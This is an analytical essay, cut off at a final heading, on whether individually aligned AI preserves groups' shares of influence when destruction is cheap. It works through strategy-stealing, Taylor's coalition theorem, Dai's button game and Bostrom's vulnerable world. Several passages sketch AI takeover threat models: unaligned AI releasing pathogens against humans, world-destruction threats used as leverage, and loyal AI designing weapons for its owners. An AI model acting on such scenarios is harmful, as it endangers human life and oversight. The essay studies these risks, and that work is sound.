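# Does Preserving Each Group's Share of Influence Against Destruction Presuppose Collective Enforcement?

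## Keeping each group's share of influence with individually aligned AI

AI alignment research aims to build AI systems that reliably do what the people behind them intend. Most of it is about how to do that, but a smaller part is about what would follow from success, such as whether humans would still decide how the future goes if every person, company and government had capable AI working loyally for it. Some argue that they would, because a group whose AI is as good as anyone else's can compete as well as anyone else. Each group should then keep about the share of power it started with, and nobody would have to supervise the competition.

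Of the several objections critics have raised to this argument, the one examined here concerns destruction. When a small party needs few resources to destroy what others own, loyal AI may protect a group's share only if somebody polices dangerous technology on everyone's behalf. The argument would then assume the collective control that its defenders hoped to do without. The full objection is a reconstruction that combines premises from different writers.

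A group's *share of influence* is the fraction of the original total of resources and power that the group can still direct to its own ends. Suppose two countries each hold half of everything, and a war destroys half of what each one has. Each country still owns half of what remains, but its share has fallen from 50% to 25%, because shares are measured against the original total and the destroyed half counts as nobody's. *Share preservation* is the claim that a group starting with a given share can expect to keep about that share through competition.

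*Individually aligned AI* is AI that reliably does what its own user or group intends and owes nothing to anyone else. An example is a tenant's AI agent that bargains for the lowest rent it can get and gives no weight to the landlord's mortgage. *Collective control* is the ability of people together to steer outcomes that no one group can steer alone. For example, households along a river can keep it clean enough to swim in only by acting together, because each controls only its own dumping. The river could still be foul even if every household had a perfectly loyal AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction between control over outcomes and control over machines, and offers a framework for how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

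### The symmetry argument

Discussions of share preservation usually start from a thought experiment in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues its own goals, controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. One would hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving human ends. Christiano supports this with an argument he takes from Jessica Taylor. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence. The AI and the 99 groups then have equal resources and equal skill, so by symmetry each should expect 1/100 of the final influence, and the humans together should expect 99%.

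The argument assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a human group of about the same size could do something analogous and end up with about as much flexible influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, where "stealing" a strategy means copying it. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes show that a player has no guaranteed win because the opponent could have used the same winning strategy first.

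"Flexible" influence, such as money, land, computing hardware or political standing, serves many different goals. The qualifier is there because people have mostly not settled what they want from the far future, whereas an AI that wants only to compute digits of pi already knows what its data centres are for. People therefore cannot copy the AI's plan down to its last step, but they can buy the same kind of data centres and decide later what to run on them. Christiano assumes that a plan that serves one fixed goal can generally be translated into one that keeps the options open.

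The formal result behind the thought experiment is in Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Her game has $n$ players. Each player $i$ picks an action $A_i$, some unknown fact about the world $X$ also affects the result, and player $i$ receives $s_i(X, A_1, \dots, A_n)$ shares, where

$$s_i \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = 1.$$

The second formula is the unit-sum condition, which requires the players' shares to add up to the whole prize however they behave. Their actions can change how the prize is divided but not its size. The game is also symmetric. If the players trade places, their shares trade places too, so no player has a built-in advantage.

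Taylor then proves that, for any whole number $k$ above 1, a coalition of at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players can secure at least $(k-1)/k$ of the shares in expectation, whatever $X$ is, provided it knows the other players' policies. The proof uses the copying trick. Suppose the opponents make up $1/k$ of the players. The coalition splits into $k-1$ blocks, each the size of the opposing group, and each block independently draws its actions from the opponents' probability distribution. By symmetry, the opponents and each of the $k-1$ blocks have the same expected share. The shares sum to 1, so the opponents expect $1/k$ and the coalition expects the rest. Setting $k = 100$ gives Christiano's numbers.

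This takes little cooperation. Taylor worried that a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would make it implausible for the large coalition to share secrets that its opponent cannot see. Her proof avoids this problem because the blocks act independently. Each block needs only as much internal coordination as the opposing coalition already has, and the 99 human groups never have to talk to one another. The result therefore appeals to people who hope that loyal AI could make central authority unnecessary.

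It also doesn't prove that every group keeps its share. Taylor's guarantee covers a large majority facing a small rival, and she shows that smaller groups have no comparable guarantee. In her example, everyone names a number from 1 to $k$, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize evenly. Suppose there are 100 players, $k = 100$, and 51 of the players form a bloc that picks one number at random and names it together. Each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing the bloc's number, so the other 49 players together expect at most 1% of the prize. Copying the bloc's method doesn't help them, because they still wouldn't know its number. Even majorities can do worse than their size suggests. A commenter on the post pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

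So every group, large or small, keeps its share only if no large bloc forms and benefits from its size, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Christiano's assumption avoids the problem by comparing only groups of similar size.

Taylor adds the caveat that agents cannot always copy each other's strategies directly, because the right way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation. A shipping company's strategy, for example, is of little use to a landlocked farm unless someone adapts it. She therefore interprets the actions in her game as "ways of turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy", and admits that it is not obvious how an agent could observe another's policy in that form and copy it.

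Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation, and he lists eleven ways it can fail, including threats to destroy value. In the discussion under his post, he explained that he meant it as something to grant for the sake of argument, so that one could say a given alignment scheme would turn out acceptably if strategy-stealing held. Wei Dai, his most persistent critic in that thread, thought it worked more like a goal for researchers to pursue. Dai also noticed that people, himself included, switched between two claims under the same name: that humans would capture a similar amount of influence, and that the outcome would therefore be good. Only the claim about influence matters for share preservation, because a group can keep its whole share and still waste it.

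### What alignment contributes

A group can copy a rival's strategy only if it can carry it out. If the rival's AI has an advantage because it thinks faster and better than people, a group without comparable AI cannot match it. A group whose AI is comparable but not loyal can carry out the strategy, but the AI, rather than the group, keeps the gains. The group therefore needs AI that is both as capable as its rival's and loyal to the group. Safety measures must also not make the AI much slower or more cautious, or groups that insist on them will compete at a disadvantage.

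Dai doubted that loyalty and competitiveness fit together even then. He argued that people make mistakes about their own interests, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will lose to one that does not. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to ask for it. Christiano answered that he had in mind something broader than an instruction to start a car company, closer to making the user money while ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, or simply acquiring flexible influence that the user can use later. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing described much humbler assistants, such as one that learns its user wants an appointment on Tuesday. Christiano said that those descriptions covered one step in training, and that the AI people finally deployed would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know everything that unaligned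 AIs know about which resources are worth having.

The exchange did not settle whether anyone can build such an AI, but it does show that "aligned" has to mean more here than following instructions literally. The AI must understand that its owner wants to keep having power, and must be good at arranging that.

### The sufficiency case

The steps below are a reconstruction of the argument that individually aligned AI is enough to keep humans in control.

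1. When powerful AI arrives, human groups hold nearly all resources and power.
2. Each group has individually aligned AI about as capable as any rival's.
3. Whatever strategy a rival uses to gain influence, each group can therefore use an analogous one and gain about as much for its size.
4. The parties compete over a fixed total, so one party's loss is always another's gain.
5. Each group can therefore expect to keep about the share it started with, without any agreement with the others.
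6. Human groups together keep nearly everything, and humans stay in control with no further collective control.

The argument offers security of holdings but doesn't promise fairness. A family that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth keeps a millionth, and a billionaire keeps billions. This is also why step 6 can look like a leap, since every household on a river could keep its savings without anyone being in charge of the river.

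The best-known denial of the conclusion is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep its workers represented and reasonably content, while one funded by taxes on AI profits has much less. Firms that replace people with AI outcompete firms that do not, and then spend some of the money pressing for laws and attitudes that favour more replacement. Without any AI plotting it, this process would leave humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* quotes from the paper. Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

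*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes, contains the fullest defence of something like the sufficiency case. The critic grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages of their own, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, these may fall to subsistence because computing hardware is easy to make, and if they don't, humans can tax them at more than 50%. The critic therefore expects the human share to stay constant. The critic also argues that competition doesn't force anyone to give property to machines, because owners can compete just as well by letting AI make as much money as possible for them without oversight.

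The critic concedes that an extreme concentration of power is likely, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, and considers the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The defence also relies on coordination, since the critic argues that governments can regulate companies and that the few leading states and firms can probably strike bargains with each other, helped by truthful AI. Those may be sound reasons for optimism, but they can't support the sufficiency case, which is supposed to work without agreements.

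Kulveit (2025) returned to the question in June with *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He imagines that each person has a personally aligned AI representative, and asks who else will have one. Corporations and states also pursue goals. He supposes, for illustration, that humans now account for 60% of the agency in the world, corporations for 20% and states for 20%. It would be odd if individuals got loyal AI and governments and large companies did not, and the large players can pay for far more computation. A person who sues a big company today faces better lawyers, but they are still human and can sometimes be outsmarted. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to an expensive corporate one. Even if the company's AI representatives were only more numerous, not smarter, they could share information and act together, which those of separate individuals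 would struggle to do.

This objection attacks step 2 of the sufficiency case. A defender can answer that a company with more computing power simply had a larger share to begin with, and keeps it. That answer only partly works, because Kulveit argues that the move from human brains to AI changes how much cunning a given amount of money can buy, in favour of organisations. He does not claim to know whether this produces a single shift in shares or a steady drain. He calls his view a bet and says that a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcome is still missing. His group tried to study the question by having various kinds of AI systems bargain with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. He does think representatives help at the margin, and the 2025 paper recommended developing them. His best guess about what else is necessary is "something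 like a state", aligned with empowering its citizens.

This dispute concerns a world in which people lose their wages, companies grow and power shifts, but the total remains for somebody to own. The critic's worst case depends on this too. The leaders of states and AI firms retreat to bunkers, or have their brains scanned, during fierce economic and military competition, and emerge later to control whatever their AI delegates have gathered. This plan works only if something is left. In Taylor's game something always is, since a player who fails to win a share has to leave it to another player. Real parties can sometimes destroy what they cannot win. Does the sufficiency case still hold when a small party can do this?

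## Why cheap destruction defeats imitation

In the sufficiency case, a group protects itself by matching its rivals' strategies, which works against a rival that takes things. If one firm wins customers with a better pricing model, its competitor can build a similar model and win some of them back. Matching helps much less against a rival that destroys things. If a rival burns down a firm's warehouse, the firm can burn down the rival's, but that destroys a second warehouse without restoring any of the firm's stock.

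*Cheap destruction* is a condition in which an actor with a very small share of influence can destroy a large part of what others hold. A ten-person laboratory that could release a civilisation-ending pandemic would be an example. A superpower that can flatten a continent is not, because its share is large, and neither is a vandal who can break one window, because the damage is small. How close today's technology has come to cheap destruction is a separate, empirical question.

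A war that destroys 90% of what every group holds leaves their relative shares unchanged, but a group that held 10% of the original total now holds 1% of it. Relative shares matter for some purposes, such as predicting who would win the next war among the survivors. The sufficiency case needs shares of the original total, because its conclusion is about how much of the future people will be able to direct. Christiano hoped that at least 99% of the universe's resources would serve human ends, and humans who own 99% of what remains after such a war do not have that. Relative shares are also an odd way to measure the outcome of a war that kills everyone except one family, since that family's share would rise from almost nothing to 100%.

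Taylor's proof in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* shows where the two measures come apart. Symmetry shows only that the opponents and each of the $k-1$ blocks copying them expect equal amounts. To conclude that each expects $1/k$, the proof also needs the amounts to add up to 1. If players can destroy part of the prize, the amounts add up to some uncertain total $T$ between 0 and 1. The symmetry step still works, but the last step now gives the majority only

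$$\frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}[T],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the expected amount that survives. The majority keeps its proportion of whatever is left, and nothing in the proof stops $\mathbb{E}[T]$ from being close to zero.

Copying can itself lower $\mathbb{E}[T]$. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources follows a plan that has a 1% chance of destroying everything. If 99 human groups of the same size each copy the plan independently, the chance that anything survives is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The humans' expected share is then about 36%, compared with the 99% that the original theorem gives.

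The strategy-stealing assumption requires only an analogous strategy, not an exact copy, so its defenders can say that people should answer arson with a fire brigade. That may be right, but copying was supposed to guarantee that an adequate answer always exists, and copying arson isn't an adequate answer. The assumption's defenders therefore have to show separately that the fire brigade works, and say who runs it.

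Timing makes the problem worse because a group that learns of a rival's first strike only when it is hit can no longer strike first. A weak rival also has good reason to hide until it is ready to strike.

### Fragility, threats and recklessness

Christiano anticipated much of this. Three of the eleven failures he lists concern destruction, and for each he gives a different reason why the victims can't copy it.

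The simplest reason is human fragility. People need air, food and freedom from lethal germs, while an AI needs hardware and electricity. An AI that doesn't care whether people live can release a pathogen against them, and they can't usefully copy the attack because a pathogen wouldn't harm the AI. A pandemic could leave every data centre running and still reduce a group's share of influence to zero by killing everyone who could direct it. Flexible influence is especially exposed because it depends on people being alive later to decide how to use it. People may be able to protect themselves, but only in ways they would hate, such as living in sealed bunkers.

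Christiano calls the next case value-sensitive bargaining. Suppose 99% of the world's agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it keeps 99% if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it is real. A majority that cares only about its expected share should therefore give in once it thinks the threat has roughly an even chance of being real.

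Few people would believe the same threat from the majority, which could gain at most 1% by threatening to destroy the world and would lose 99% by doing it. Splitting the majority into 99 groups, as in the original thought experiment, makes each group's threat as believable as the minority's. But a hundred groups cannot each have half of the world, and the number of parties that might carry out a threat rises from one to a hundred. Christiano says he has no strong view about how severe this problem is, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

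Some actors may not care whether the world survives, which lets them use productive but dangerous strategies that careful actors can't copy. Christiano thinks this recklessness isn't a big deal overall, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but he doesn't think they are so few that accidents become the larger danger. He adds that this depends on the technology and that he could easily be wrong. His estimate is reassuring about recklessness, but it doesn't help the sufficiency case much, because it relies on deliberate destruction being the larger danger.

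A small share can also make an actor with ordinary values reckless. Suppose a group can gain 0.1% of the world's wealth by taking a 1% risk of destroying everything. A group that owns half the world would lose about 0.5% of the world's wealth in expectation, so it should refuse. A group that owns 1% would lose only about 0.01%, so it should accept if it cares about nothing but its own holdings. The large group could copy the gamble, but that would make it poorer in expectation.

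### Wei Dai's button game

Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano about the assumption in 2019, later built a small game to show how the power to destroy can decide a contest even when nobody uses it. Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. They value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
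| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would like to win but would be fairly content if B won. B cares only about winning, and doesn't mind whether A wins or everything is lost.

A moves first and has a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, but pressing the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

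The way to solve such a game is to start from the last decision. If B has the button, pressing it is worth $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ to B, passing is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, and surrendering is worth nothing. B will press. A can foresee this, and compares:

- pressing: $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$
- passing, after which B presses: $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$
- surrendering: $2$

So A surrenders, and B takes the whole prize without either player pressing the button. This happens even though A had the same button and had it first.

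Dai traces the problem to the game's violation of the unit-sum condition, since the button can leave the prize with nobody. The outcome changes if pressing never wastes the prize. Suppose the other player wins in the 40% of cases where nobody does now. B would still press if given the button. For A, pressing is now worth $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2 = 2.6$, passing is worth 2.4 and surrendering is still worth 2. A therefore presses, and wins 60% of the time.

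The result also depends on how A values B's victory. If A valued it at 1.5 instead of 2, A would press rather than surrender, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruin for both. The game therefore shows that a party that minds destruction can lose to one that doesn't, even when both have the same weapons, but not that cautious parties always give in.

One reply to Dai is that the real world is close enough to unit-sum once people have solved alignment. People who care mainly about the very long run care mostly about the resources of distant galaxies, and few events on Earth change the total to be divided. Dai answered that large wars could destroy some of those resources, and that even without a war, the possibility of one gives the less altruistic side a threat that the other side can't copy.

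He also argued that a race into space could waste resources without anyone attacking anyone. In his model, A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by burning what they have. If A burns $c_A$ and B burns $c_B$, A ends up with

$$(0.5 - c_A) + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}.$$

The first term is what A has left, and the second is the part of the new galaxy that A wins. When each player chooses the best response to the other, both burn 0.25 of a galaxy. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to burn very little, each could have had almost a full galaxy. A quarter of the original two galaxies is gone even though each player matched the other perfectly. A real race might waste much less, since a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light gains little from extra fuel.

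In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished this kind of waste from failures of strategy-stealing. In a wasteful race, every party would prefer a deal, so he is fairly optimistic that parties can coordinate to avoid it. In a strategy-stealing failure, an agent's values put it at a disadvantage, and a deal may be impossible. His example is competition with a "locust-like" agent, which wants to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake and so has no reason to agree to stop.

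When destruction is easy, those able to cause it may or may not have something to gain from a treaty. Two cautious governments with doomsday weapons both do, but a group that wants the world to end does not.

### How the risk grows with the number of groups

So far there has been one attacker, or two players. The sufficiency case imagines many groups, each with its own capable AI, and under cheap destruction their number matters a great deal. Suppose that each of $N$ groups has an independent 0.1% chance per year of destroying everything. The chance that the world gets through the year is

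$$0.999^N.$$

This is 99% with 10 groups, 90% with 100, and only 37% with 1,000, even though each group is equally careful in all three cases.

The growth comes from each group being able to destroy far more than it owns. Suppose instead that a group could destroy only what it owns. Ten equal groups could then each destroy a tenth of the world, and a thousand could each destroy a thousandth. With the same 0.1% chance per group, the expected loss is 0.1% of the world per year in both cases. Dividing power among more groups adds a great deal of expected damage when each group can destroy everything, because a group's destructive power then doesn't shrink with its wealth.

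Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same kind of model to ask how long civilisations last. If $E$ actors each have the means to end civilisation, and each has a probability $P$ per year of using it, then the chance of surviving $y$ years is

$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}.$$

Civilisation has a 50% chance of ending within about $0.7/(E \times P)$ years, so doubling the number of actors, $E$, halves that time. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts $E$ at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a future genetic weapon, he estimated how many people might have the skill to use it by counting scientists who had published on genetic techniques. About 180,000 author names appeared on at least five such papers between 2008 and 2015.

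With that many actors, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting a century only if each person's yearly probability of ending it were no more than about one in 26 million. The count is a crude proxy for the number of people who could make and spread a weapon, since publishing five genetics papers doesn't demonstrate that ability and some authors publish under more than one name. The one-in-26-million limit would still apply if the ability ever became that common.

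Real groups would not be equally careful, so *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts a more dangerous actor as several ordinary ones. If ten groups each have a 0.1% yearly chance of destroying the world, an added group with a 5% chance counts as fifty of them. The world's yearly chance of survival drops from 99% to 94%, and most of the danger comes from the added group. Sotos points out that one capable actor certain to use its weapon brings the expected lifetime to zero, however responsible everyone else is.

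This creates a problem within the sufficiency case, whose second step gives every group an AI about as capable as any rival's so that no group falls behind. If AI that capable can also design weapons of mass destruction, this step also multiplies the number of groups that can destroy everything. An individually aligned AI has no obligations to outsiders, so it would have no reason of its own to refuse to design such weapons.

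### Vacuum decay

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave the most extreme example, writing that vacuum decay might let agents with few resources destroy everything unless there is policing or prevention everywhere.

In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of space. The state we live in may be the lowest only locally, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. If a large enough bubble of a lower-energy state formed, its wall would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. People in its path would get almost no warning, because light from the bubble would arrive barely ahead of the wall.

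*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, gives a 90% chance that our vacuum is unstable in this way and about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger its decay on purpose. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that a civilisation could do this at around 40%. These estimates are guesses about physics that nobody can yet test.

Triggering vacuum decay may take very little energy. By the essay's calculation, one route takes less than a kilojoule, about enough to lift an adult by a metre. But it would require arranging many Higgs bosons, which are very short-lived particles, in an exact configuration that no known method can produce. Another possible route, through tiny black holes, seems to need galaxy-scale engineering. The essay therefore considers deliberate vacuum decay very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or even the solar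 system.

So a "small" holder in this example may have to own a galaxy. That is still a tiny share if humanity has spread across billions of galaxies, so the example fits the definition, but it doesn't show what a small group could do this century.

Vacuum decay also shows why being able to hold territory isn't enough. Another commenter on the talk gave an 80% chance that space favours the defender, since whoever reaches a star first could defend it with few resources against others who want it. But vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so an actor who causes it isn't trying to capture the star, and making capture difficult doesn't stop them.

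*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a civilisation spread over many star systems might contain hundreds of thousands of independent actors, and that without very widespread and effective governance, one of them would almost inevitably set off a galaxy-ending disaster.

### Correlation, partial damage and defence

That "almost inevitably" depends on the actors' risks being independent. Suppose that all 1,000 groups in the earlier example would attack only in the same crisis, which has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year. Each group is as dangerous as before, but the world's yearly chance of survival is 99.9%, not 37%. Dependence can also raise the total risk, as when one group's preparations frighten its neighbours into making their own. The probabilities also wouldn't stay fixed for centuries. Sotos leaves out near misses, which might make people more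 careful, or might kill enough of them to make the survivors desperate.

In the model, every attack also destroys everything. If each attack instead destroyed half of what remained, then with 1,000 groups the expected amount left would be 61% of the original after one year and less than 1% after ten. Partial damage would therefore slow the loss but not stop it. Even vacuum decay might leave something, because the expansion of the universe limits how far a bubble can reach. According to *Destroying the universe*, some galaxies on the frontier of settlement would escape. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* similarly suggested that probes moving apart at close to the speed of light could make total extinction impossible, though most of what people could have had might still be lost. A loss that large would be a near-total failure on the measure that the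 sufficiency case needs.

Defence could change the result more than either of these. In Sotos's model it reduces $E$, because an actor whose attack would fail doesn't have the means to end civilisation. If better vaccines and air filters left only 10 of the 1,000 groups able to succeed, the yearly chance of survival would go back up to 99%. Whether a group can get this protection by itself depends on the weapon. A sealed building with clean air protects the people inside from a pathogen, whoever released it, but no building protects anyone from vacuum decay, so a group in the bubble's path is safe only if nobody starts one.

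## The argument that cheap destruction requires shared policing

If a group cannot defend itself against a weapon, its share of influence depends on what every other group does. The objection to the sufficiency case builds on this dependence. The steps below are a reconstruction, because different defenders hold different parts of the argument.

1. When destruction is cheap, groups keep their shares for long only if something stops nearly every potential destroyer.
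2. No group can stop all of them by acting only on its own holdings.
3. So, if shares are to last, someone must restrict what other groups may possess or do.
4. A restriction that binds everyone is collective enforcement.
5. Collective enforcement is a form of collective control.
6. So the sufficiency case depends on the collective control that its defenders hoped to do without.

*Collective enforcement* means that people jointly make rules on dangerous technology and impose them on everyone, including those who did not agree. A worldwide ban on growing smallpox, with inspectors who may enter any laboratory, would be an example, but a treaty that binds only the countries that sign it would not.

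Steps 1 and 2 are empirical. They depend on how many groups could destroy a great deal, how likely each is to do it, and whether the others have their own defences. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Steps 4 and 5 are conceptual, because they concern what counts as collective enforcement and collective control. Step 6 is the conclusion.

### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning is much older than AI. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill one another. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, people have reason to distrust each other and to strike first, and even those who would be content with what they have can end up at war. Hobbes concluded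 that they could have peace only under a common power.

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that if a great multitude would keep the rules of justice without a common power over them, we might as well suppose that all mankind would do the same. Nobody would then need government at all, "because there would be peace without subjection". According to the sufficiency case, groups with loyal AI could have a very similar kind of peace.

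Hobbes did not extend the argument to world government. He thought kings also live without a common power and keep their guns trained on each other, but their subjects suffer much less from this than individuals would without a government, because kings protect their subjects' work. A seventeenth-century assassin could kill a king but could not destroy his country. If a small group could do both, states would have less reason to consider themselves an exception to the argument.

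The modern form of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

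His main example, "easy nukes", changes one fact of physics. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that you could make one by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have had a secret that any inventive science student could soon work out. He could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why.

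A government that believed Szilard's warning might close every physics department, but the dismissed students would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

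The *vulnerable world hypothesis* says that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

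- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups inside their borders from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people act largely for money, status or comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

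Even in well-run countries, the police fail to prevent some murders. These countries survive because a murderer rarely kills many people, but they would not survive the same failure rate if each murderer could destroy a city.

This can be true even if no single attack destroys everything. Bostrom imagines a five-person team that needs a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. A weapon that destroys one city could also be enough if anyone could make it in an afternoon, because hundreds of people might each use one independently.

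### Whether the world is growing more vulnerable

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want much stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh this reason.

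The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards anything like easy nukes. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see anyone show a data series in which guns, germs, planes or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as many people claim they do.

Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted the lethality of weapons through history and found that it rose very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

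This is a good reason not to assume that cheap destruction has already arrived, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball would appear as a sudden jump. No one could have foreseen Hiroshima from a 1944 chart of the most powerful bombs. Cost per death can also mislead. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and the same is true of anyone who copies a recipe or software.

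Hanson doubts that people live, or will soon live, in the kind of world that step 1 describes. This doubt does not affect the reasoning in the six steps. Someone who shares it can still accept that the sufficiency case would fail in a world of easy nukes.

### How complete the policing has to be

Step 1 includes the words "nearly every" because a small number of remaining destroyers can still do enormous harm. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 groups has an independent 0.1% chance per year of destroying everything. Suppose policing makes some of these groups harmless and has no effect on the rest.

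| Groups that policing stops | Groups left | Chance of surviving 1 year | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 37% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 100 | 90% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 10 | 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 99.9% | 95% |

With $n$ groups left, the chance of surviving 50 years is $0.999^{50n}$. Police who stopped 90% of the thousand groups would leave the world almost no chance of surviving that long, though a police force that prevented 90% of murders would be extremely successful. For a 90% chance of survival, the police could miss only two of the thousand groups.

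Police can also fail to stop people they are watching. Stopping 99% of every group's attempts gives the same 61% chance of surviving 50 years as stopping all attempts by 99% of the groups. If the police watch only 99% of the groups and stop 99% of those groups' attempts, the two kinds of failure add up and the chance falls to 37%.

The groups that escape policing are likely to be more dangerous than average, but the table treats them as typical. A group that is planning an attack has the most reason to hide, and law-abiding groups are the easiest to regulate. If governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, which could make fuel for bombs as well as power stations, companies such as General Electric and Hitachi would probably comply and North Korea probably would not. Suppose that policing stops 999 groups out of 1,000, and the remaining one has a 5% chance per year of attacking. The world's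 chance of surviving 50 years is then 8% instead of 95%.

The figures also assume that the groups' risks of attacking are independent. In the earlier case where all 1,000 groups would attack only in the same crisis, the world would have a 95% chance of surviving 50 years without policing. But stopping 99% of the groups would not raise that chance, because the other ten would still attack in that crisis.

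Bostrom expects little from reducing the number of people who want destruction, though this might seem easier than watching everyone. In his policing example, he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000, and halving the number would still leave more than 4,000.

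He estimates that halving the residual might reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. A technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people may be about equally likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed to devastate civilisation lies between the old total and the new one. That is unlikely, because the number needed could fall anywhere across several powers of ten, while the two totals differ only by a factor of two.

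The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks this treats the residual too much like a fixed list of people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that researchers need to know which experiences turn someone into a potential destroyer. He names the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the residual. If so, policing that drifts towards totalitarianism could create more of the potential destroyers it is meant to stop.

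This would make step 1 harder to satisfy. Suppose policing stops 99% of the groups but makes each of the ten that escape five times as dangerous. The chance of surviving 50 years then falls from 61% to 8%. Ćirković gives an illustration from fiction and calls for research but doesn't measure the effect, so the real effect could be much smaller. Even a small effect would mean that the police cannot simply become harsher until the chance of survival is high enough.

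### Why a group cannot do this alone

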